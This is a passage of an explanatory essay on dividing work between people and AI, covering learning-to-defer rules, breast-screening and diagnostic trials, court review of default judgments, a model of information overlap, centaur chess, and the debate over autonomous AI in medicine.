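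- **The person and the AI make mistakes on different cases,** so that one can correct the other.

Someone still has to know when to rely on the person. An organisation can set a rule in advance for which cases go to the person and which go to the AI. Or it can let the person choose case by case and organise the work so that the AI's mistakes are easier to notice.

### A rule for who decides

Under deferral, the AI decides some cases by itself and passes the rest to a person. In the simplest version, it passes on every case where its confidence falls below a fixed level. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that this ignores how good the person is. If an AI is often wrong about melanomas that lack the usual dark pigment, but the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the AI should decide those cases despite its low confidence. In their alternative, "learning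 to defer", the system uses past cases to learn where the person does well and where they do badly.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved which rule makes the fewest mistakes. For each case, the system does the following:

1. It estimates the chance that the AI's answer is right.
2. It estimates the chance that the person would be right on a case like this one.
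3. It sends the case to the person if the person's chance is at least as high as the AI's, and otherwise lets the AI decide.

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 skin lesions to diagnose and knows from past cases how accurate the AI and the doctor are on each kind.

| Kind of lesion | Cases | AI right | Doctor right | Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dark moles | 600 | 95% | 85% | AI | 570 |
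| Lesions without pigment | 200 | 60% | 50% | AI | 120 |
| Unusual moles on patients the doctor knows | 150 | 70% | 90% | Doctor | 135 |
| Warts | 50 | 92% | 96% | Doctor | 48 |

The doctor alone would get 793 cases right and the AI alone 841. The rule gets 873 right, even though it sends a fifth of the cases to the doctor, who is less accurate overall. Dividing the cases only by the AI's confidence, with a cut-off of 75%, would get 851 right, because it would send the doctor the lesions without pigment, where the doctor is less accurate than the AI, and leave the AI the warts, where the doctor is more accurate.

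The rule can also take the doctor's time into account. If consulting the doctor is considered a twentieth as bad as a wrong diagnosis, the AI should diagnose warts itself, because the doctor is only four percentage points more accurate on them and would need to be more than five points better to justify the consultation.

An AI that works under such a rule doesn't need to be good at the cases it passes to a person. Mozannar and Sontag therefore trained the AI and the rule together, so that the AI could concentrate on cases the person gets wrong. In one test, a simulated expert recognised five of ten kinds of picture perfectly and guessed at the rest. With 2,000 training pictures, the jointly trained system was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 62.3% for a system whose AI learned the task without regard to the expert.

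This kind of specialisation can backfire when the person sees the AI's advice on every case and has the final say. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, argue that people lose trust in an AI that contradicts them when they feel sure, and then ignore it when they need it. They propose switching between two AIs, one trained to agree with people where people are confident and one trained to be accurate where they are not. This raised team accuracy by up to 9% over a standard AI, but people's reactions to the advice were calculated with a formula, not observed. The formula assumes that confident people never follow the AI, so agreeing with their mistakes cannot lower the team's accuracy.

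### What the rule needs and how it fails

To estimate where a person does well, the system needs past cases with both the correct answer and the person's unaided answer. These records are expensive to collect, so Mozannar and Sontag tested whether a small number would be enough. They used small photographs in ten categories, such as cats and horses, and had people's answers for only 5,000 of the 55,000 pictures used in training. From those answers they predicted which of the remaining pictures people would get wrong.

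The combined system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the person alone. The AI kept 52% of the pictures and got 99.2% of them right, which implies that people were right on about 93% of the harder ones it passed to them. A simpler method, which trained the AI without regard to the person and then compared its confidence with the person's, was right 95.1% of the time, no better than the person alone.

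Madras and colleagues tested a case in which the person has extra information but uses it unevenly. They used court records to predict whether defendants would reoffend, with a second computer model playing the judge. This simulated judge had one more fact than the AI but made erratic decisions about younger defendants, and was less accurate than the AI overall. The best combinations still did better than either alone, because the AI learned to pass more of the older defendants to the judge. However, the extra fact was whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend violently, which gives away part of the answer and which no real judge could know when making the decision.

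A deferral rule can become harmful if the person changes. Suppose a new doctor joins the skin clinic and gets only 60% of the unusual moles right, because the patients are strangers. The total number of correct decisions falls from 873 to 828, which is worse than letting the AI decide everything.

The AI's performance can shift too. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial installation of Google's mammography AI at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service. The new data differed enough from the earlier test data that the AI's cut-offs needed resetting.

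Deferral also makes such changes harder to notice. Once the AI judges all the ordinary moles, the clinic stops learning how well the doctor would have judged them. A clinic could guard against this by having both the doctor and the AI judge a random sample of cases.

The combined system can also be less fair than either of its parts. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged harmless tweets as hateful or offensive when they were written in African-American English. The gap was about 23 percentage points for the AI and 3 for a simulated person, but 45 for a standard deferral method that combined them.

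### Who reads what in breast screening

Breast screening is the best-tested case of dividing work between people and AI. Two radiologists ordinarily read every mammogram, although the great majority show no cancer. Studies of AI in screening count the cancers detected, the women recalled for further tests, and interval cancers, which screening didn't detect and which are diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

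In Sweden's MASAI trial, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, compared the results with those from mammograms read by two radiologists without AI.

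Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied a different arrangement in Germany, called PRAIM. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and one or both could use the AI. The AI tagged about 57% as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it acted as a safety net, raising an alarm only if the radiologist had already read the mammogram and found nothing.

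In the table, the figure with AI comes first.

| | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomised trial | Observational study |
| Women | 105,934 | 461,818 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 22 and 20 | 37.4 and 38.3 |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | Not compared directly |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 and 1.76 | Not in the 2025 results |

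The MASAI figures for detection and workload come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The MASAI recall rates come from Sánchez and cover only the first 80,033 women.

The MASAI trial tested whether the AI arrangement would raise the interval-cancer rate by 20% or more, and the result ruled that out. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the data fit anything from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial does not establish a reduction.

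Screening with AI caught 80.5% of all cancers, including those that appeared between screenings (interval cancers), compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The extra cancers detected would have produced about two-thirds of the rise in the share caught even if the number of interval cancers had not changed. If some of those extra cancers would never have caused harm, finding them raises the percentage without helping anyone. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel considers this unlikely to be the main explanation, since most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

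The concern is greater in PRAIM, where the clearest increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer that is confined to the milk ducts and does not always progress. Its rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance.

PRAIM's results also depend on a large statistical adjustment. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each mammogram, and some used it for those tagged normal and then switched to other software for the rest. Before the adjustment, the recall rate was 44.5 per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without. After the adjustment, the rate was slightly lower with AI. The adjustment held up in several checks, but a randomised trial would not have needed it. Some of the authors work for Vara, which makes the AI.

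### What the screening trials don't test

Neither MASAI nor PRAIM has an AI-alone arm. In MASAI, at least one radiologist read each mammogram, and in PRAIM, two did. Both studies compare radiologists who have AI with radiologists who don't, so they can show augmentation but not synergy. The AI alone might have done better than the radiologists using it, just as well, or much worse. MASAI also introduced the risk scores and the marked areas together, so it can't show which led to the extra detections.

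PRAIM gives some idea of what radiologists added when the AI tagged a mammogram as normal. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 such mammograms, but recalled 1,905 women to do so. That is about 95 recalls per cancer, compared with about 7 per cancer across all the mammograms in the AI group. The AI's alarms led to 204 cancer diagnoses after a radiologist had found nothing. Radiologists dismissed slightly more than half of the alarms they saw, and the study can't yet show how often they were right to do so.

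Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, recalls would have been 15% lower, and radiologists would have had 57% fewer mammograms to read. However, the calculation can't include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

A Spanish trial, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), tested this kind of arrangement. The AI cleared low-risk examinations by itself, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Compared with standard double reading of the same 31,301 women, this reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. But it also raised recalls by 14.8%, and the researchers could not rule out an increase larger than the limit set in advance. Allegretto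 reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the recall rate went from 4.8% to 5.5%.

In this trial, the AI alone could clear a woman but not recall one. The trial therefore tests removing the person from the easiest cases, where a person has least to add. It does not test who should decide the difficult ones.

Some evidence on how well AI performs alone comes from old mammograms whose outcomes are known. In the NHS study of Google's system, the AI caught 54.1% of cancers and the first radiologist caught 43.7%, though the AI raised slightly more false alarms. But the first radiologist is only one of the two readers in a normal screening team.

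### Getting two independent opinions

PRAIM's safety net requires the radiologist to give an answer before seeing the AI's. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a stricter separation in the British GEMINI study. Two people read each mammogram and a third settles any disagreement, all without seeing the AI's result. If they decide against a recall but the AI recommends one, two or three senior readers look again. Hiding the AI's result keeps its mistakes from influencing the first readers, although this design uses the AI only to add recalls.

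Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether it matters if the doctor or the AI gives a diagnosis first. They gave 70 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4. Some doctors saw the AI's diagnosis before giving their own. The others answered first, using conventional resources such as medical websites, and then saw the AI's diagnosis. The AI could produce a summary of where the two agreed and disagreed, with criticisms of each diagnosis. Specialists scored the answers without knowing who had written them.

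| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| AI's opinion second | 82% |
| AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors scored clearly higher with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but neither arrangement did better than the AI alone. The paper's abstract gives the AI's score as 90%, which appears to be the median. The differences between the AI and the doctors using it were not statistically significant, but the AI's score is based on only 30 answers, too few to show that they were equally good.

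Whether doctors saw the AI's opinion first or second made no clear difference to their overall score. But doctors who saw it first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% interval 1.1 to 16). Among those who saw it second, scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

One reason may be that the second opinion was not independent. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The doctor's answer sometimes influenced the AI even when the AI was instructed to disregard it. A hospital could avoid this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the doctor's view.

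The summary of agreements and disagreements may have helped. In an earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, which used the same cases, doctors with an ordinary chatbot did not improve significantly, although the AI alone scored about as well as it did here. But 32% of its doctors had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this trial, so experience could also explain the difference. The written cases in both trials supplied all the facts. In a clinic, a doctor decides what to ask and examine, and may learn things that never reach the AI.

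### Reviewing default judgments

A court can issue a default judgment against someone who doesn't respond to a lawsuit. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County check up to 30,000 requests for such judgments in debt cases each year and spend about four minutes on each. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI built with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to help them. For each legal requirement, the AI recommends an answer and quotes the passages that support it, with links to the highlighted text in the original documents.

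The researchers tested it with 66 law students, who had 80 minutes of training and then up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases. Half of the case reviews used the AI. The correct answers came from the majority view of three trained research assistants. With the AI, students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average and 26% faster.

The last column of this table shows the score someone would get by approving every requirement without reading anything. It is calculated from the number of defects in the cases.

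| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI | Approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim made in time | 78% | 87% | 88% | 84% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 91% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 97% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 100% |
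| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 91% |

Students using the AI did better than both the AI alone and unaided students on six of the seven requirements. Their lead over the AI averaged about one percentage point, or about 14 of 1,428 decisions, and was not statistically significant. The AI clearly improved the students' decisions (augmentation), but there is only weak evidence that students and the AI together did better than either alone (synergy).

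Accuracy is also a poor measure here, because most requirements were met. Approving everything would have scored 94% on average, the same as the students with the AI, while missing every defect. The court had granted all 92 requests in a sample, although six had defects serious enough for rejection.

Based on the published rates, students with the AI caught about 75 of the 89 defects and raised about 76 false alarms, while unaided students caught about 67 and raised about 143. The AI therefore helped mainly by reducing false alarms. Catching defects matters most to debtors, but the paper doesn't report how many the AI caught alone, so we can't tell whether students using it caught more.

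Several features of the task made good results possible. The files averaged 55 pages, so finding a payment date was slow, but checking a highlighted one was quick. Fok and Weld argue that people need answers they can verify in this way. Gains were largest on requirements that involved searching many pages for a particular fact. The students were also only one to nine points less accurate than the AI, so they had a realistic chance of being right when they disagreed with it. They caught most of its mistakes, and Worledge and colleagues suggest that the students and the AI may have made different errors.

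The experiment can't separate the effect of the quotations from that of the recommendations, because students saw either both or neither. Court staff would also have less time than the students did, but more experience with such cases. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court, which could show whether staff keep checking the quotations once the work becomes routine.

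## How the best arrangement changes as the AI improves

In the 1,000-case example, the team fell further behind the AI when the AI's accuracy rose from 90% to 98%. An arrangement that suits one version of an AI may therefore be wrong for the next. Amin and colleagues, whose Bayesian framework models correlation neglect, work out when a decision should go to the person, the team or the AI alone.

### A model built from cues

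Suppose a doctor estimates how many days a patient will spend in hospital from cues such as the patient's age, a blood test and whether anyone is at home to help. An AI combines its own cues into a single estimate. Information overlap, written λ (lambda), is the share of the AI's cues that the doctor also has. If the AI uses six cues and the doctor has four of them, the overlap is two-thirds.

In the model, the doctor sees the AI's estimate but not the cues behind it. The doctor knows how accurate the AI is but double-counts the cues they share, as the radiologists who read chest X-rays seemed to do.

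The value of a piece of information is how much it would reduce someone's expected error if they used it perfectly. The marginal value of the AI's estimate is the further reduction for someone who already has the doctor's cues.

An AI can be nearly useless alone and still have a high marginal value. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect it in 70% of ill patients and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy ones. If either is used alone, a patient who triggers an alarm has only a 6.5% chance of being ill, which may be too low to justify treatment. If the doctor and the AI rely on independent evidence and both raise the alarm, the chance is 83.1%. By contrast, an AI has almost no marginal value to a specialist if it detects only what the specialist has already seen on the same X-ray.

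People rarely use advice perfectly, so the model subtracts a penalty:

error of the person alone − error of the team = marginal value − penalty

If errors are squared, the penalty is the average squared distance between the doctor's final estimate and the estimate a perfect user of the AI would have given. The AI's help does harm when the penalty is larger than the marginal value.

### A doctor with 12 cues

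Suppose the doctor has 12 cues, all cues are equally informative, and knowing how long patients usually stay is as informative as 12 cues. On a scale where someone with no cues has an expected squared error of 100, the doctor's is 50. The table shows what happens as the AI gains cues while the overlap stays at two-thirds.

| AI's cues | Cues the doctor also has | Doctor alone | AI alone | Team, perfect use | Team, double-counting |
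|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | **50.0** | 66.7 | 48.3 | 50.7 |
| 12 | 8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 45.5 | **48.1** |
| 15 | 10 | 50.0 | **44.4** | 43.2 | 46.5 |
| 18 | 12 | 50.0 | **40.0** | 40.0 | 44.9 |

Bold marks the lowest error, leaving aside the column for perfect use.

When the AI has 6 cues, its estimate could reduce the doctor's error by 1.7, but double-counting adds 2.4, so the doctor does better without it. When it has 12, its estimate could reduce the error by 4.5 while double-counting adds 2.7, and the doctor and the AI together do better than either alone. With 15 cues, the AI still helps the doctor, but a hospital would get better estimates by using the AI's alone.

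The doctor would gain more from seeing the AI's cues than from seeing its estimate. With the 6-cue AI, a doctor who saw those cues would have 14 different cues and an error of 46.2, which is lower than the doctor could achieve even by using the estimate perfectly.

### The formulas and the three patterns

Let *h* be the number of cues the person has, *a* the number the AI has, and *p* the number that prior knowledge is worth. (Amin and colleagues use precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. When all cues are equally informative, counting them comes to the same thing.) If *T* = *p* + *h* + *a*, the expected squared errors are proportional to:

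- person alone: 1 ÷ (*p* + *h*)
- AI alone: 1 ÷ (*p* + *a*)
- team: 1 ÷ *T* + 2λ*a* ÷ *T*²

The last term for the team is the cost of overlap. It disappears when the person and the AI share no cues.

Comparing these errors gives two thresholds. The AI's help improves on the person alone when

*a* > (*p* + *h*)(2λ − 1)

and the AI alone beats the team when

*a* > [*h* − 2λ*p* + √((*h* − 2λ*p*)² + 8λ*h*(*p* + *h*))] ÷ 4λ

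In the example, *p* and *h* are both 12 and λ is two-thirds. The AI therefore starts to help at 24 × ⅓ = 8 cues and should act alone from (−4 + √1,552) ÷ 2.67, or about 13.3 cues.

The team can be the best choice only if the overlap is below ½ + *h* ÷ 2(*p* + *h*), which is 75% here. The limit is higher for a person with more cues, so an expert can tolerate more overlap than a novice. Depending on the overlap, the best choice changes in one of three ways:

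| Overlap | Person alone is best | Team is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | Never | Up to 24 cues | Above 24 |
| Two-thirds | Up to 8 cues | 8 to 13.3 | Above 13.3 |
| Five-sixths | Up to 12 cues | Never | Above 12 |

When the doctor already has less than half of the AI's information, even a weak AI helps, because the new information it adds outweighs the harm from counting the shared information twice. When the doctor already has two-thirds of it, a hospital should withhold a weak AI from its doctors, introduce it once it improves, and later let it act alone. At five-sixths, the two should never work together. For example, if the AI has 12 cues and shares 10 with the doctor, each has an error of 50 alone, but their error together is 51.9.

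These are theoretical results about estimating a number. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real work to future research, so a hospital couldn't yet look up its own λ. The model does imply that an AI's benchmark score is not enough to decide whether doctors should see its advice.

### Does the AI alone always win in the end?

In all three patterns, the AI should act alone once it is good enough. Amin and colleagues call this "ultimately unavoidable" if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it.

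If people learned to allow for overlap, the team would never do worse than the AI alone. In the table, perfect use of the 15-cue AI gives an error of 43.2, compared with 44.4 for the AI alone. The advantage disappears at 18 cues, when the AI has all the information the doctor has. Learning to allow for overlap keeps the person useful for longer, but a gain of about one point may not be worth a doctor's time. People would also need practice on cases with known answers, which few experiments have given them.

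Real people may also make other mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimates only about 30% as much weight as their own judgement. Adding this underweighting to the model reduces the harm from a weak AI, because it partly offsets the double-counting. With the 6-cue AI, the team's error would fall from 50.7 to 48.6, lower than the doctor's error when working alone. With a strong AI that has many cues the doctor lacks, the same underweighting would lose most of the AI's benefit.

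The model also assumes that overlap stays fixed. Amin and colleagues argue that if an AI picks up cues at random from a fixed pool, such as text on the web, the share of its cues that the person also knows stays about the same as the AI improves. They expect overlap to depend mainly on the field of work and to change little from one generation of GPT models to the next. But developers don't have to choose data at random. An AI with a new kind of sensor might gain cues that no doctor has, which would lower the overlap and make the AI a better partner.

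People can also reduce the overlap by looking for information the AI lacks. Suppose the doctor and the AI have 12 cues each and share eight. If the doctor replaced six of the shared cues with equally informative ones that the AI didn't have, the team's error would fall from 48.1 to 37.0, even though neither would do better alone. Amin and colleagues also suggest training AI to predict what people miss instead of what they already know.

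### Information the AI can't get

Some cues may never reach the AI, such as how a patient looks when getting out of a chair. The model includes such cues, and they weaken its conclusion that the AI must eventually act alone. Rearranging the second threshold shows that the AI alone beats the team only if it has more than this share of the person's cues:

½ + *h* ÷ 2(*p* + *a*)

The share of the doctor's cues that the AI needs before it overtakes the team is always above one-half. If more than half of those cues stay out of its reach, the AI alone never overtakes the team, however many other cues it gains. If the overlap is fixed, each improvement also gives the AI more of the doctor's cues, so it eventually has nearly all of them unless the pool of data runs out first.

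Suppose the AI has 50 cues and the doctor still has 12. The AI's error alone is 19.4. If they share only five cues, the team's error is 18.4, so the doctor still helps even though the AI has four times as much information. If the AI has all 12 of the doctor's cues, the team's error is 21.5 and the AI should act alone. The better choice switches from the team to the AI alone at eight shared cues.

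A person with private information can still make the team less accurate than the AI alone by giving the AI's advice too little weight. If the doctor gave the 50-cue AI only 30% of its proper weight, the team's error would be 24.9, much higher than the AI's alone, even if the two shared only five cues.

### Chess teams after 1997

Chess programs once lost to people and now beat them, with a period in between when teams of a person and a program did best. Writers often date that period loosely. The first well-known match between computer-assisted players can't show when it began. In June 1998, a year after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played in León, Spain, each with a program to consult, and drew 3–3. Since both had a program, the match could not show whether a team would beat a program alone.

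Better evidence comes from eight online "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008, in which entrants could use any programs and helpers they liked. Teams of people and programs, known as centaurs, played against programs playing alone. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, reports that the teams did better overall, although the programs had some spectacular successes. The teams' advantage was greater in all-play-all events than in open tournaments with pairings made at short notice, and he attributes this difference to preparation.

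In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, used Stockfish 4, a stronger program from 2013, to judge the quality of the moves in 850 performances from the freestyle events and about as many by programs in other events of the same years. Of the 50 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move, 42 came from freestyle events. But when he ranked performances by the average size of their errors, freestyle entrants took slightly less than half of the top places. The programs that did best on that measure had played with longer time limits, so the comparison was somewhat unfair to the teams.

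In November 2013, Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages* described the teams' lead as real in 2008 but nearly gone. A tournament that began three months later tested this directly. Thirty invited entrants played one another, and each could choose before every round whether to play as a team or let a program play alone. Nickel, the tournament director, counted the 96 games between teams and programs in the first 18 rounds:

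| Teams' opponents | Teams won | Drawn | Teams lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All programs | 24 | 59 | 13 |
| A private program on powerful computers | 4 | 22 | 4 |
| Other programs | 20 | 37 | 9 |

The teams scored 55.7% of the points, or about 54.4% after adjusting for how often they had White, which moves first. If the two sides had been equally strong, a gap in wins this large would have occurred about one time in ten. The teams' entire lead came from games against the other programs, and they scored evenly against the private program. A team still won the tournament with 20.5 points out of 29, one point ahead of second place, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014).

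Nickel's account explains why the lead was so small. People could steer the game towards positions that the opposing program played badly, and could investigate when their own programs disagreed. But they also lost time, made mistakes operating the programs and sometimes interrupted a useful analysis. One team missed a win because its player trusted programs that rated the position a draw. In later tests, Stockfish took about three minutes to find the winning move.

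Teams had little advantage left by 2017, when a $20,000 event was held. In the forum thread *$20,000 ICUC*, one participant still thought teams were stronger but called the gap "negligible", and said that playing as a team was more a matter of style than strength. Thomas Zipproth, a programmer who took part, warned that mouse slips and lost connections would now decide results between strong programs. Another thread, *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, lists errors in the official record of who had played as a team, so the final standings are a poor guide to whether teams or programs playing alone were better.

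Programs caught up with human-computer chess teams gradually. The teams had an advantage from 2005 to 2008, a small one at most in 2014, and almost none by 2017. In Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that programs had been too strong for the teams for years. He added that a program now also chose between programs that disagreed, which had once been the person's main job.

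### How far the chess example goes

Chess followed the order that the model predicts, but probably for a different reason. Chess players are limited by how well they can work out the consequences of a position, and teams did well because people and programs made different mistakes in doing this. From the cues alone, we would expect no period in which teamwork helps, because the player and the program see the same board and their cues overlap completely.

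Chess supports the idea that using an AI well is a separate skill. In *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) followed 112 players through ordinary tournaments and tournaments in which they teamed up with chess programs. In ordinary chess, a rating one standard deviation higher raised the chance of winning by about 22 percentage points. When teams played each other, chess ratings hardly mattered, but a record in earlier team games that was one standard deviation better raised the chance of winning by 7.6 points. Programs still caught up with even the best of these team players.

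The teams' advantage may also have faded partly because there is a limit to how much better play can improve chess results. Strong programs draw most of their games, and many players believe that perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw. Once a program rarely loses, a person who slightly improves its moves will seldom turn a draw into a win. Medical diagnosis is still far from such a limit.

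avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, passed on a prediction by the writer Gwern that no team of person and machine would stay useful for more than ten years before the person became a liability. One reader objected that chess, with its limited options and nothing hidden, says little about other work. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov should then not have drawn general lessons from chess teams in the first place. The objection applies to both sides, since chess can't show that teams will last in medicine or that they won't.

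The most important difference between chess and medicine is hidden information. A chess program has the whole position, so its human partner has no facts to add, but a doctor may learn something decisive from a patient that never enters the record. In the model, that kind of information can keep the doctor and AI together ahead of a much stronger AI working alone, but only until someone installs a system that records the consultation and passes it to the AI.

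## Whether doctors should keep the final say

American medical bodies want doctors to keep the final say. The American Medical Association (AMA) prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that AI assists, and the American College of Physicians holds that AI "should not replace physician decision-making". Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla disagree in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion essay published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026. They argue that AI alone will probably provide better care than doctors using AI in the parts of medicine that consist of thinking.

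### The argument in JAMA

The essay's reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI alone already equals or beats doctors at five tasks: getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases.
2. Where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, adding a doctor to correct it makes the results worse.
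3. The gap will widen, because AI is improving quickly and doctors who rely on it may lose skill.
4. So AI alone will probably be ready for some of this work, and maybe much of it, by 2030.

Emanuel and colleagues would leave surgery, childbirth and other hands-on procedures to people. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), they also make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. This exception follows from their argument because its second premise covers only tasks on which AI is already ahead.

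Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists several other caveats. Most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. Rules on liability, regulation and payment make it hard to test AI alone on real patients. A few recent studies found that doctors did as well as AI or better, including on cases with unusual features. Language models also still fail unpredictably in tests designed to provoke errors.

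Two of the authors stand to profit if the argument is accepted. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary-care company. His father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* also reports that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with health care holdings. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replied that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend, and that the thesis is plausible anyway.

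The argument may still be right, but the authors' interests are a reason to look at how they chose their evidence. They dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. But their starkest clinical example of doctors doing worse than the AI they were using also comes from an old version, GPT-4 in 2023.

### Does AI alone beat doctors?

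These are some of the results that the essay cites for its first premise, as reported by Medical Economics, epocrates and Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026):

| Task | Cases | AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a medical history well | 159 simulated consultations | 85% | 50% |
| Prescribing appropriate treatment | 159 simulated consultations | 90% | 37% |
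| Naming the right diagnosis first | 377 complex cases (doctors saw 302) | 60% | 15.9% |
| Recommending the best treatment | 461 real patients | 77.1% | 67.1% |

The lead is smallest in the last row, the only row that Physicians Practice describes as using real patient cases. Some comparisons also put the doctors at a disadvantage. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as doctors and spent 19% less on tests, but the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

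Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, came closer to ordinary practice by studying 79 randomly selected patients from a Boston hospital's emergency department. OpenAI's o1 model, released in December 2024, and two experienced doctors each gave a second opinion on each patient at three stages of the visit. Two other doctors scored the lists of possible diagnoses without being told who had written them, and said more than 80% of the time that they couldn't tell.

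The table shows how many lists contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it, calculated from the published percentages.

| Stage | AI | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 52 of 79 | 43 | 38 |
| Examination by an emergency doctor | 55 | 48 | 40 |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 63 | 60 | 54 |

The AI did best at every stage, but its lead over the better doctor fell from nine patients to three as more information came in, and a lead of three patients out of 79 could easily be due to chance. According to epocrates, the version that *Science* published in April 2026 covers 76 cases and has a similar result on arrival, where the AI scored 67.1% and the doctors scored 50.0% to 55.3%.

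The emergency study supports the first premise for one task. It did not test the second, because no doctor worked with the AI. Brodeur and colleagues also point out that emergency decisions are often less about naming the disease than about how urgent a case is, where to send the patient and what to do at once. The AI read only text, while a doctor at the bedside can also see and hear the patient. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) that the AI would probably have done worse with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. Another, Raj Manrai, said that none of the team thinks the findings support replacing doctors.

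Doctors can still outperform AI on unusual cases. Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Julien Anriot, Luc Thomas and colleagues in which 652 doctors and three AI systems sorted skin lesions into nine categories. The researchers deliberately included rare and atypical tumours among the 1,117 cases.

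| | Correct category |
|---|---|
| Dermatologists with over 10 years' experience | 74.2% |
| Best AI, using the close-up skin image alone | 72.2% |
| The same AI family, with clinical photographs and patient details | 66.3% |
| All doctors, on average | 65.9% |
| Doctors with under a year's experience | 59.1% |
| Older AI system | 56.7% |

The experts won by two points, and the best AI beat the average doctor by six. Which comparison matters depends on who would otherwise see the patient. A clinic with no experienced dermatologist could do better with the AI.

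The best AI was further ahead when the task was only to tell benign lesions from malignant ones. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the percentages of malignant and benign lesions identified correctly) was 0.82, compared with 0.65 for doctors overall. It correctly identified 94% of the benign lesions, which implies that it caught only about 70% of the malignant ones. The doctors caught more cancers but raised many more false alarms. A patient who would rather have an unnecessary biopsy than a missed melanoma might still choose the doctor.

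The cases came from a standardised test, and the researchers did not measure how well doctors and AI would do together. The study therefore tested neither their suggestion that AI could act as a second reader for dermatologists nor the idea of letting it act alone.

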